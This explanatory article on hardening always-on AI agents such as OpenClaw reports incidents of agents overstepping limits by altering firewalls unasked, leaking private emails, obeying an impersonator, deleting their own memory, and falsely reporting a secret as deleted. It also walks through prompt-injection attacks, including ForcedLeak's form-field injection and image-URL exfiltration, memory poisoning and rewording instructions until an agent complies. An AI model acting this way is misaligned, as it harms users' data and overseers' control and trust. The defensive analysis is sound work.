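# Hardening always-on AI agents for enterprise operations

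## What an always-on agent is and why it is harder to defend

An always-on agent is an AI agent that runs continuously, starts work when a message or a schedule triggers it, and keeps state between sessions. An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, so it can search a mailbox, run a program or edit a file, while a plain chatbot can only answer. Most people who have used an agent have used it in a window for a single task. An always-on agent instead runs on a server or a spare laptop with a set of logins, and it keeps working when the person who installed it is away.

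The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that appeared in November 2025 and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Small companies also run such agents, including one called Claudie. These agents appeal to businesses because tickets arrive at night, servers fail at weekends, and much of an on-call engineer's work is routine. But the traits that make them useful outside working hours also give attackers ways in that a supervised assistant does not.

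Suppose an online furniture shop runs an operations agent. The agent reads customers' support tickets and the staff chat channel. It can restart the shop's services and open a code change, which is a proposed edit to the shop's software that an engineer reviews.

### One message, from ticket to memory

At ten past three, a customer files a ticket saying that the checkout page hangs after she enters her card number. The ticket system is one of the agent's channels, the places from which it accepts messages. A connector converts the ticket into the internal format that the agent uses for every channel and hands it to the gateway, the long-running process that receives messages and passes them on. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps the connections open, routes each message by source and type, maintains the session, and handles authentication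 and access control. For the shop, the check amounts to confirming that the message came from the ticket system, which it did. The gateway has no way to tell whether the customer is honest.

The next part is the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The harness combines the engineers' standing instructions, the recent messages, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from memory that look relevant, and the customer's ticket into one long text. The model reads all of it and produces more text. Some of that output is a tool call, a structured request such as one for the last fifteen minutes of the payment service's logs. The model can't run the request itself, so the harness runs it with the credentials the harness holds, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

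The agent finds in the logs that the payment service has run out of database connections. It restarts the service, confirms that checkout works, and opens a code change that raises the connection limit, with a separate tool call for each step. After the agent replies to the customer, the harness writes a note to long-term memory that checkout hangs when the connections run out and that a restart helps. Three weeks later, another customer complains about checkout, and the harness puts the note back into the context.

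*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides this same path into eight stages and gives a typical failure for each. Weak authentication at the gateway lets a stranger's request run inside a valid session. A corrupted note biases planning in later turns. Tools with too many privileges let a bad output cause damage directly, and a careless reply leaks secrets. An attacker's text also ends up in the logs, where it can mislead whoever investigates afterwards. The paper makes a design argument and does not measure how often each failure happens, but it does show how much of the exposure lies in ordinary software around the model.

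### What a coding assistant has that the agent lacks

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the assistant proposes a command and she approves or rejects it. If the assistant has just read a web page and now proposes to upload her private keys, she can refuse. Her refusal is a security control, but not a strong one, because people tire of prompts and click through them. It is also getting weaker by design. Simon Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which takes most actions without asking, the default in its coding tool Claude Code for several paid plans (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). Still, the programmer started the task, knows what she asked for, and can stop it.

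The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats how independently an agent acts as the first thing to settle about it. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the NCSC's scale, which runs from agents that only suggest, through agents that act with a person approving each step, to agents that act entirely alone. The furniture shop's agent, at ten past three, is at the far end of this scale. The more independently an agent acts, the more harm a mistake or a break-in can do, and the stronger the controls need to be.

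An always-on agent runs with nobody watching, so it can do damage even when nobody is attacking. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that was given a basic request for a security diagnosis. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services without authorisation until the system was inaccessible. Each tool call was defensible given the one before, but a person at the keyboard would probably have stopped the agent at the firewall. At the shop, a vague ticket about "slow pages" could start a similar sequence overnight, and nobody would see it until breakfast.

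A stranger can also start the shop's agent by filling in a web form, whereas the coding assistant starts work when its user types. An attacker can therefore choose when to attack and try as many times as the form allows. Hostile text can reach the agent through logs as well as tickets, because logs often contain whatever customers typed into the address field.

An always-on agent needs standing credentials. The programmer's assistant mostly uses her access while she works, but a key that has to work at three in the morning must always be within the harness's reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that thieves get hold of agents' keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them badly. It also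 warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep exploiting that "allow" decision long after it should have lapsed. This matters more for an always-on agent because it may have started up long ago.

The programmer's assistant loses most of what it read when she closes her session, but the shop's agent saves notes. A note made from a ticket may keep the ticket's content without recording that a stranger wrote it.

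People with different clearance also share the agent. A trainee on the shop's support desk isn't allowed to restart services or read payment logs, but the agent is, and the trainee can write to it in the chat channel. Security engineers have long called this kind of agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its high privileges at the request of someone with low privileges. ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate it with an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which would leave an investigation without those logs. This happens because the agent's own permissions allow both actions and nothing in the system checks the requester's permissions.

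### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Stricter permissions for the trainee would solve part of this, but a message can still work as an order when its author has no permissions at all. This is prompt injection, in which the model takes text in a message, page or file as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. In the shop, a ticket might open with an ordinary complaint about a wardrobe and, further down, contain an instruction to include the payment service's settings in the reply.

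The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison misleads people. SQL injection can be properly fixed with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. This fix works because databases already handle commands and data differently.

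A language model has no such division. It receives the engineers' instructions, the customer's ticket and the log lines as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts which token comes next. Developers can train a model to give the engineers' instructions more weight, and they can mark the ticket as data. Both measures make an injected line less likely to work, and David C recommends marking for that reason, but neither builds the distinction into how the model processes text. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

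External filters that look for hostile text face the same difficulty, since an attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sharply criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. The problem is worse for an agent that accepts messages all night, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a good monitoring team would notice twenty strange tickets. David C likewise points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of one, provided a person or an automated system is monitoring them.

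David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and putting the limits outside it, in ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. He takes one rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's agent, with a stranger's ticket in its context, could look up the public status page and draft a reply, but it could not restart anything. That would stop the wardrobe ticket, but it would also stop the agent from fixing the checkout page at ten past three, which was the reason for having it. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

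### The lethal trifecta, and what memory adds

In a June 2025 essay, Willison describes how to judge which agents are in most danger without predicting the attack. He names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating externally that could carry data off. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Loading an image from a web address is enough to send the data, because the address can contain the stolen text.

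The shop's agent has all three capabilities, since it can read customer records and service logs, takes in tickets from anyone, and answers them. Willison recommends breaking up this combination, and he observes that vendors who fixed such holes in their own products usually did so by closing the channel to the outside. He is more pessimistic about people who assemble an agent from separately made tools, because no single vendor can see the resulting combination. Operations agents are nearly always assembled this way.

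The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. An attacker could make the shop's agent restart the payment service every ten minutes using only the ticket form and the restart tool, without private data or an outgoing channel. An operations team that removed only one of the three elements would protect its records but could still leave its services open to disruption.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. An injected instruction would otherwise have to work in the session in which it arrives, but an agent with persistent memory can store it and act on it later. An attacker can also split the instruction into fragments that look harmless individually, let the agent store them over days, and rely on it to combine them when the right tool is available. A filter that inspects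 each message on arrival won't catch these fragments.

The company argued from scenarios, but Deng and colleagues demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw. They planted an invented policy rule in the agent's long-term memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the rule and refused a harmless request. That outcome is mild, but the method would work just as well with a more harmful rule. Wang and colleagues point out that the influence can outlast its source, because deleting the hostile web page or ticket doesn't delete what the agent saved to memory.

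Memory seems closer to an "accelerant", Palo Alto Networks' other word for it, than to a fourth element. Removing any one of Willison's three elements prevents the theft, but an agent with no memory can still lose its data within a single session. Memory does, however, defeat the most natural way of breaking up the trifecta, which is to split the agent's work. Suppose one of the shop's sessions reads tickets and never sees customer records, while another handles the records and never sees a ticket. If the two share a memory, a note from the ticket session brings the stranger's text into the records session, which then has all three elements even though neither session was given them all. Palo Alto Networks found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date, so nobody can clear out what strangers wrote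 without wiping everything.

### What an operations team asks of any service

Much of this problem is familiar to the shop's engineers, who set similar requirements for any program before they let it near production. The program must have a named identity, so that its actions can be traced to it, and only the privileges its job requires. It must produce audit logs that it cannot alter. The engineers must be able to revoke its access quickly, patch it, and replace its keys and passwords on a schedule. Somebody must approve its changes, and there must be a way to recover when a change goes wrong. An always-on agent makes nearly all of these requirements harder to meet, because it tends to start with its owner's login and broad rights, and to keep the key it was installed with.

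In 2026, national agencies published three sets of advice on agents that are relevant to this list. The six-agency guide from May is the most detailed. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved, the NCSC issued interim advice, which Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions.

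| Requirement | For the shop's agent | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Named identity | An account of its own, separate from any engineer's | A distinct identity for each agent (ASD's ACSC; NCSC, per Mascellino), and a registry that shuts out unknown agents (ASD's ACSC) |
| Least privilege | Restart rights for three services, not for the whole server | The minimum for the task (both), with network access denied by default where possible (NCSC) |
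| Audit logs | A record of each ticket, tool call and result | Full logs to which the agent has no write access (ASD's ACSC) |
| Quick revocation | One switch that cuts off its keys and its network | An immediate halt, including the link to the model (NCSC); a shutdown practice (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
| Patching | Current versions of harness, gateway and add-ons | Up-to-date components from trusted sources, on an approved list of versions (ASD's ACSC) |
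| Secret rotation | No key that lasts for months | Short-lived credentials (both), which expire when the job ends (ASD's ACSC) |
| Change approval | An engineer's review before new code goes live | Human approval for high-impact actions (ASD's ACSC); human oversight of higher-risk activity (NCSC) |
| Recovery | A way back to last week's configuration and memory | Rollback to a known-good version (ASD's ACSC); a containment check before the agent resumes (NIST, NSA and CISA) |

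Together, the agencies cover the whole list, but they give identity and privilege pages of detail and patching only a few lines, mostly about checking components before installation. They don't say how fast to update a running agent, so a team will have to take that from its ordinary patching rules. The agencies go further than the traditional demand on secrets, with keys that expire when the task ends. Such a key needs no rotation schedule, and a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

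The October practices fit the shop less well than their subject suggests. They are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though by their own description they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent's action. That definition covers the outage that followed from a vague request, but appears to exclude an agent obeying a hostile ticket, because an adversary directed it. The shop needs a plan for both kinds of incident, and at ten past three it may not know which kind it is dealing with.

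The May guide raises the question of whether the shop should have this agent at all. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to critical systems. They also list system resets among the actions that should wait for a person's approval, along with network egress (traffic leaving the agent's environment) and the deletion of critical records. Read strictly, this means the agent must wake an engineer before restarting the payment service, so it saves her very little. The guide leaves some room for judgement because it asks operators, never the agent, to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Restarting one stalled service takes seconds and loses a few half-finished orders, so a reasonable team might let the agent do that alone but require approval to restart the database behind it.

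## OpenClaw, a personal agent put to work for whole companies

The programmer Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna and released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. After a trademark dispute, he renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 and then OpenClaw on January 29. Within weeks it had more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*.

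Companies adopted it almost as quickly. The security firm AISLE described people deploying it in "enterprise Slack workspaces, internal tools, customer-facing services" before the project had finished writing its security model. The project has grown too. Steinberger now runs a team inside OpenAI, a foundation is forming around OpenClaw, and two people handle each release, which he used to do alone. NVIDIA contributed engineers and work on NemoClaw, a policy layer around the agent. Steinberger writes that most of the recent hardening addresses threats in multi-user setups that most of his users never face. He did the work because the users who do face them now run OpenClaw in production.

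### One trusted person per agent

Steinberger sets out the trust model in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw site with figures up to 30 April 2026. Each agent serves one trusted person. Anyone else who can talk to the agent will "share its tool access", which he says is by design. This makes sense for a single owner, because the laptop, mailbox and passwords all belong to the same person and the agent doesn't need to keep different people's access separate.

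When a team shares an agent, it easily becomes a confused deputy. Suppose the furniture shop's finance clerk connects the agent to the accounts so that it can chase unpaid invoices. Anybody in the staff channel can then use it to find out what the shop pays its suppliers. The agent also stores the clerk's notes in a memory that it uses when working for the warehouse. If the log records only that the agent opened the accounts, nobody can later tell who it was acting for.

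Steinberger advises companies to split agents and credentials at each trust boundary, where data or requests need checking because the two sides are not equally trusted, and to turn on sandboxing, which limits a program's access to files, processes and the network. The shop would then run a finance agent with the accounts key and an operations agent with the restart tool. This would work, but the shop would have more keys to manage and more software to patch. It would also lose the single agent that could see both an outage and the refunds it caused, which was a good part of the appeal.

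Meanwhile, OpenClaw has moved towards shared use. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, introduced cloud sessions in which several people work with one agent, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in *The Register*. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe optional roles for team members but warn that these roles limit collaboration inside one trusted installation and do not isolate hostile users from each other. A company can use the roles to keep careless colleagues from taking actions they shouldn't, but it still needs separate agents to protect against malicious ones.

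### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people other than the owner can talk to an OpenClaw agent. In February 2026 they set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the lab's real ones. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory files and access to the group chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

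The researchers did not try to measure how often attacks succeed, and they did not write up every failed attempt. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so the paper shows what can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

Several failures involved private data. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash complained about a lost email, said time was short, and asked for a list of recent messages to help sort it out. Ash returned 124 records and then, on request, the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email. But when a researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

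Another researcher changed a Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. The trick failed in the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher, because Discord gives each account a permanent ID and Ash noticed the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had none of that history and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and accepted a new administrator. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in OpenClaw's ordinary code, where connectors for fifteen messaging platforms repeatedly checked senders by details that a sender can change.

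A third researcher used Ash's memory to gain lasting control over it. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and the researcher soon added "holidays", each with instructions for the day. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server, tried to talk other agents into shutting down and passed the link to another agent. Deng and colleagues had planted a false rule directly in an agent's memory, whereas Ash's memory held only a link, so an administrator who inspected the memory file would have found nothing hostile in it.

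Agents also reported work they had not done, and an engineer who reads such a report the next morning has no reason to check it. One researcher told Ash a secret by email and later pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it wiped its email setup and said the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

The agents withstood some attacks. One was not fooled by instructions hidden in encoded text and in a picture, and it resisted more than fourteen variations on fake system commands. Ash refused to forge a sender's address, and Jarvis refused to edit stored emails without going through the mail program. Most of the failed attempts were recognizable as attacks, while many of the successful ones resembled hurried requests from a colleague.

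The study provides less evidence about how agents run unattended. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist, and it can also run scheduled jobs, but Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used either feature. People initiated most of the actions, and scheduled jobs often failed until a software update on 10 February.

### What survives the maintainer's reply

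Steinberger objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator rights, broad command-line access, no sandboxing and its guardrails disabled, and then presented the results as what users get by default.

The paper supports most of his factual claims. Shapira and colleagues state that they loosened the default settings, lifted all restrictions on tools and gave some agents administrator rights. They also acknowledge ignoring OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. According to the study's web page, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", so an agent that listed its files for a stranger was partly following instructions.

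So the study cannot show how a default installation behaves. Much of the damage depended on unrestricted use of the command line. This includes the wiped email set-up and some background processes that Ash started with no end condition. Tighter settings would have prevented some of this damage and reduced the rest.

His point about sandboxing is weaker. The virtual machines protected the lab's own computers, but nothing inside them restricted the agents. Steinberger's advice that groups should turn sandboxing on also implies that it is off by default. According to ClawBeat's summary, version 2.0 added a new sandbox for untrusted code, which was also off by default.

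His reply is weakest on the leaks of private data. Ash and Jarvis only had to read a mailbox and write an answer, which any email agent must be able to do, and a sandbox around the file system would not have stopped them. The person impersonating Chris got in because the agent accepted a name as proof of identity. Fewer permissions would have limited what the impostor could destroy, but the agent would still have followed the impostor's orders. Falsely reporting that a secret had been deleted also required no special permissions.

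Steinberger responded to the leaks by saying that strangers should never have been in the channel, and under his trust model he is right. But a company that puts one agent in a channel shared by forty employees recreates a mild version of the experiment, even with every guardrail on.

### What users report

The experiment covered six agents in one lab. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is a broader study of public complaints from OpenClaw's users and developers. The three researchers, from York University in Toronto, started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, which the researchers read and narrowed to 162. They also collected 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern.

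They matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. This gave 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, which they grouped into eight categories.

| Category | Instances | Share | A typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | The agent sent messages its owner had not permitted |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Badly configured gateways leaked keys and chats |
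| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | A hostile email or web page could steer the agent |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill, or add-on package, copied cloud credentials |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Logins and keys sat in plain text files |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Public addresses led straight to the agent |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A retry loop used about two million tokens overnight |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No log showed what the agent had done |

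Akhond and colleagues assigned a label when a report contained evidence of a weakness, without testing whether anyone could use it in an attack. Reddit supplied 63% of the instances from fewer than half of the reports, because the average Reddit post produced two instances and the average GitHub issue about one. A single post about an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unprotected passwords and missing logs counts several times. The table therefore reflects how people set OpenClaw up and what worries them as much as it reflects faults in the code. The researchers note that it may also leave out companies, which seldom discuss their failures on Reddit.

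Even so, the lead of access problems is wide, and it is what one would expect when people stretch a one-person design. The advice in the comments points the same way. The researchers extracted 543 suggestions and sorted them into seven groups:

- least privilege and access control (27%)
- isolation of the agent's environment (17%)
- monitoring and auditing (14%)
- vetting of skills and plugins (12%)
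- handling of credentials (10%)
- human approval (10%)
- network restrictions (10%)

One user, for example, recommends giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes. Much of this list matches what the national agencies ask for, although Reddit users arrived at it by running the agent at home.

Akhond and colleagues conclude that users are making up for safeguards the software ought to have by default. Steinberger's post explains why adding them is difficult. OpenClaw serves both companies and individuals running it on a single machine, such as a Mac Mini, and a default strict enough for a company will annoy those individuals. Some of the hardening took features away from them, although the old behaviour was fine for their use.

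### What 1,309 advisories can and cannot show

Steinberger's post also gives the project's own count of security advisories, which describe a flaw, its severity and usually the fix. Outsiders submit drafts privately, and the maintainers decide whether to publish them. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 drafts, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 in some other state. Of the 109 drafts marked "critical", they published 14 and rejected 95.

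That is a rejection rate of 87% for critical reports and 54% for all the others. Steinberger takes this as a sign that the scariest reports are the most likely to be nonsense. His examples include reports that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do, and reports that someone who already holds the access token can do harm with it. The incentives support his reading, since a flaw that gets a CVE, the public identifier for software vulnerabilities, is in his words a "career trophy". AISLE claimed in the headline of its own post to be the number one source of OpenClaw disclosures, and said it accounted for about one in five.

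A high total therefore reflects how closely people have examined the software as well as how weak its security is. A competing agent with ten advisories may be safer, or it may have been examined less closely. Updates fix many of the flaws in the 535 published advisories, and others affect features the shop has never switched on, so the shop's installation has fewer open holes than the total suggests.

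The number of rejected reports needs to be read with equal care, because "invalid" here means invalid under OpenClaw's trust model. The maintainers check each report against a policy file that lists expected behaviour. If somebody reports that a colleague in a shared channel can use the owner's tools, the maintainers can reasonably close the report because the design permits this, but the shop would still want to know about it. The count doesn't show how many of the 746 are of this kind, and the maintainers graded the reports on their own software.

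Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by where the flaws lie, a total consistent with published counts. The gateway accounts for 121 and the chat connectors for 119, together just over half. Only 11 concern the text that the model reads, where prompt injection occurs.

Advisory statistics understate the problem of prompt injection. Advisories work well for recording faults that a patch can correct, such as a missing permission check. Prompt injection barely shows up in them because, as David C argues, it may never have such a fix.

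Steinberger also writes that far fewer reports now arrive, and he credits the hardening. The other study's dates are consistent with a decline, with 150 advisories in the last twelve days of February and 247 in the next six and a half weeks. Better code would produce such a decline, but so would a stricter policy file that discourages people from filing, or researchers moving on to a newer target.

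### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit avoids some of these difficulties because engineers confirm each finding before anyone counts it. OpenClaw was audited in 2026 under Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI supplies AI models and the security firm Trail of Bits supplies people. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the models produce a "firehose" of findings that mixes real flaws with plausible false ones. OpenAI says security engineers review the findings before they reach a project's maintainers, so that the programme does not add to the maintainers' backlog of reports.

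The results came out in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. These correspond to 27 private advisories, so the number of advisories can differ from the number of flaws even within a single audit. OpenClaw fixed all the actionable findings in version 2026.8.1 and in a long-term support version.

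The auditors found no critical issues, which is encouraging for a project that had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April, but some may remain. OpenAI also has a stake in the outcome because it supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, though the reviewers came from Trail of Bits.

In some cases, OpenClaw lost permissions as a request passed through several steps. In others, it had more than one internal name for the same thing, and its checks treated those names differently. It also sometimes checked one resource or action at the start and then used a different one. The six-agency guide from May had warned against relying on such early checks.

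### When access ends in the middle of a task

Suppose a contractor at the furniture shop asks the agent at 11:40 to move 40,000 product photos to a new server and post a progress report every hour. The gateway checks that the contractor may do this, and the agent begins. At noon the contract ends and the shop removes the contractor's access. The gateway now rejects new messages from the contractor. But if the check at 11:40 was the only one, the job keeps running into the evening with the contractor's permissions, copying files to a server that the contractor may control.

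According to ClawBeat, one of the audit's main lessons was that OpenClaw has to check permissions while a task runs, so that revoked access ends at once, even for work in progress. This means looking up the requester's current rights before every tool call instead of reusing a copy made at the start. The lookup is quick compared with the time the model takes to generate the call.

The same check has to cover everything the task has started. An agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, schedule a follow-up, or leave an approval request pending, and each of these can remain active after the permission behind it has ended. The notes for version 2026.8.1 list fixes for several such cases. Removing a device now ends its old connection and its workers' access. Scheduled jobs lose their tools once the account that created them no longer exists. Cancelling a run also clears its pending approval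 requests.

Revoking access leaves gaps that are harder to close. An operator can give a recurring job standing permission to run one exact command. If she revokes it, the change takes effect the next time the job tries to start that command, but a copy already running may finish. To stop it immediately, she has to kill the process, which could leave half the photos on each server, so the shop also needs a way to resume or undo the move. If the agent has passed a key to an outside service, a check inside OpenClaw can't cancel the key, so the shop has to revoke it with whoever issued it.

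The new version lets administrators choose a permission level for each session, from read-only to full access, but according to the release notes, existing sessions without a level keep their old settings. An always-on agent may have been in the same session for months, so after the upgrade somebody at the shop still has to go through the open sessions and set a level for each one.

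## Hostile messages that make an agent call outside services

Checking permissions before every tool call stops an agent from working for somebody who has lost access. It doesn't help when a stranger's message prompts the agent to make a call it has permission to make.

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop files a ticket about a late sofa. The ticket also contains an instruction to look up the delivery on a tracking site and include the shop's recent orders in the lookup. The agent looks up deliveries every day, so the model treats the instruction as routine and produces a call to its web-browsing tool. The harness confirms that the agent may use this tool and sends the request. The tracking site belongs to the attacker, who finds the orders in the site's visitor log.

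The attacker needed neither a password nor a bug in the shop's software. The request left the shop's server through an approved tool, under the agent's own account, and the receiving site handled it like any other visit. In the shop's log, it looked like dozens of other lookups that day. To spot the theft, an engineer would have to read the full web address and notice that it contained far more than a tracking number.

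An injected message can also direct the agent to a service the shop already uses. If the agent can issue refunds, a ticket might cause it to refund a sofa that arrived on time. The payment company would pay because the request carries a valid key from a long-standing client. A list of approved destinations wouldn't catch this, because the payment company is on the list. The shop would need another control, such as a clerk's approval for refunds above a certain amount.

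Li and colleagues point out that an agent has to read untrusted material as part of its normal work, so its operators can't simply keep that material away from it.

### ForcedLeak, an attack through a sales form

In 2025, Noma Security demonstrated this kind of data theft on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma found that an attacker could reach the agent through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets visitors to a company's website fill in a form and saves each entry as a possible customer. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak.

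According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker submitted the form with instructions hidden in its Description field, and the entry went into the company's database. When an employee later asked Agentforce a routine question about incoming leads, the agent retrieved the entry and carried out the attacker's instructions along with the employee's. It searched the customer records for sensitive information and put what it found into the web address of an image. The request for that image sent the data to the attacker's server.

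Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which restricts the domains from which a page may load images and other content, should have blocked the last step. Martin (2025) reports in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* that Noma considered a way around this policy essential to the attack. Noma found a Salesforce-related domain that was still on the allowlist although its registration had expired. Anybody could buy the domain for as little as $5 and receive whatever the agents sent there.

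This failure was due more to poor upkeep than to allowlists themselves. Someone adds a domain to the list because they trust its owner, but the software checks only the name, so the entry stays valid when the owner changes. The furniture shop has the same problem if it stops using a courier and leaves the courier's domain on its agent's list. Somebody has to review the entries regularly.

Noma also blamed form fields that accepted hostile text without adequate cleaning, employee questions that were easy to predict, and an agent that could search too widely. David C's rule, which lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have prevented the overly wide searches. With a stranger's form entry in its context, the agent could still have summarised the entry for the employee but not searched the records of other leads, so the rule would have removed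 little useful function here.

ForcedLeak still depended on an employee asking a question. An always-on agent that processes each lead on arrival would remove that step, so the attacker would not have to guess what the employee might ask or wait for the question.

### How Salesforce fixed it

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On September 8, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents, and Noma announced its findings on September 25. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

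The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* both give ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score probably comes from Noma's disclosure, since the list in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had no entry for ForcedLeak as of early October 2025. The score doesn't indicate whether criminals ever used the flaw.

Under the new rule, an agent can't generate or call an outside web address unless an administrator has approved the domain. Salesforce described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The software will block the image request even if the model fails to recognise a hostile form entry and follows the attacker's instructions.

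According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the rule requires administrators to list every outside site that an agent needs, including feedback forms and help pages, or the agent's links to those sites stop working. Each approval also applies across the company's whole Salesforce installation, even if the domain was added for only one agent.

An approved domain may also host material from people the company doesn't trust. The security firm PromptArmor advises against broad patterns that let in sites with user-generated content. It also recommends blocking images from approved domains unless the agent needs them. However, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as its example, and anyone with an account can publish a document there. Many companies will need to approve Google Docs anyway, but doing so also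 approves documents published by outsiders.

In August, before the address rule took effect, Salesforce had made another change to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Its agents began to ask for confirmation before ten named actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. The advisories don't connect this change with ForcedLeak, and it would not have stopped the theft, because loading an image was not one of the ten actions. Confirmation is better suited to cases like the false refund, where the agent makes a harmful request to a legitimate service. Even then, the agent has to ask someone other than the customer who wrote the hostile message, because that customer will approve the action.

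Neither change removed hostile text already in the database, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions. An operations team would similarly have to search an agent's memory after an attack.

Itay Ravia, who heads the research group Aim Labs, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. He expected more such flaws in agents that retrieve stored documents before answering. Most agents that companies would want for support or sales work this way.

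### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

ForcedLeak shows one route through one product. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives a wider view, based on six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and most of them took requests through chat. The ones that the team could exploit usually had some of the same four failures:

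- **No access control.** This was the most common failure. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees, but any authorised user of the internal network could talk to them.
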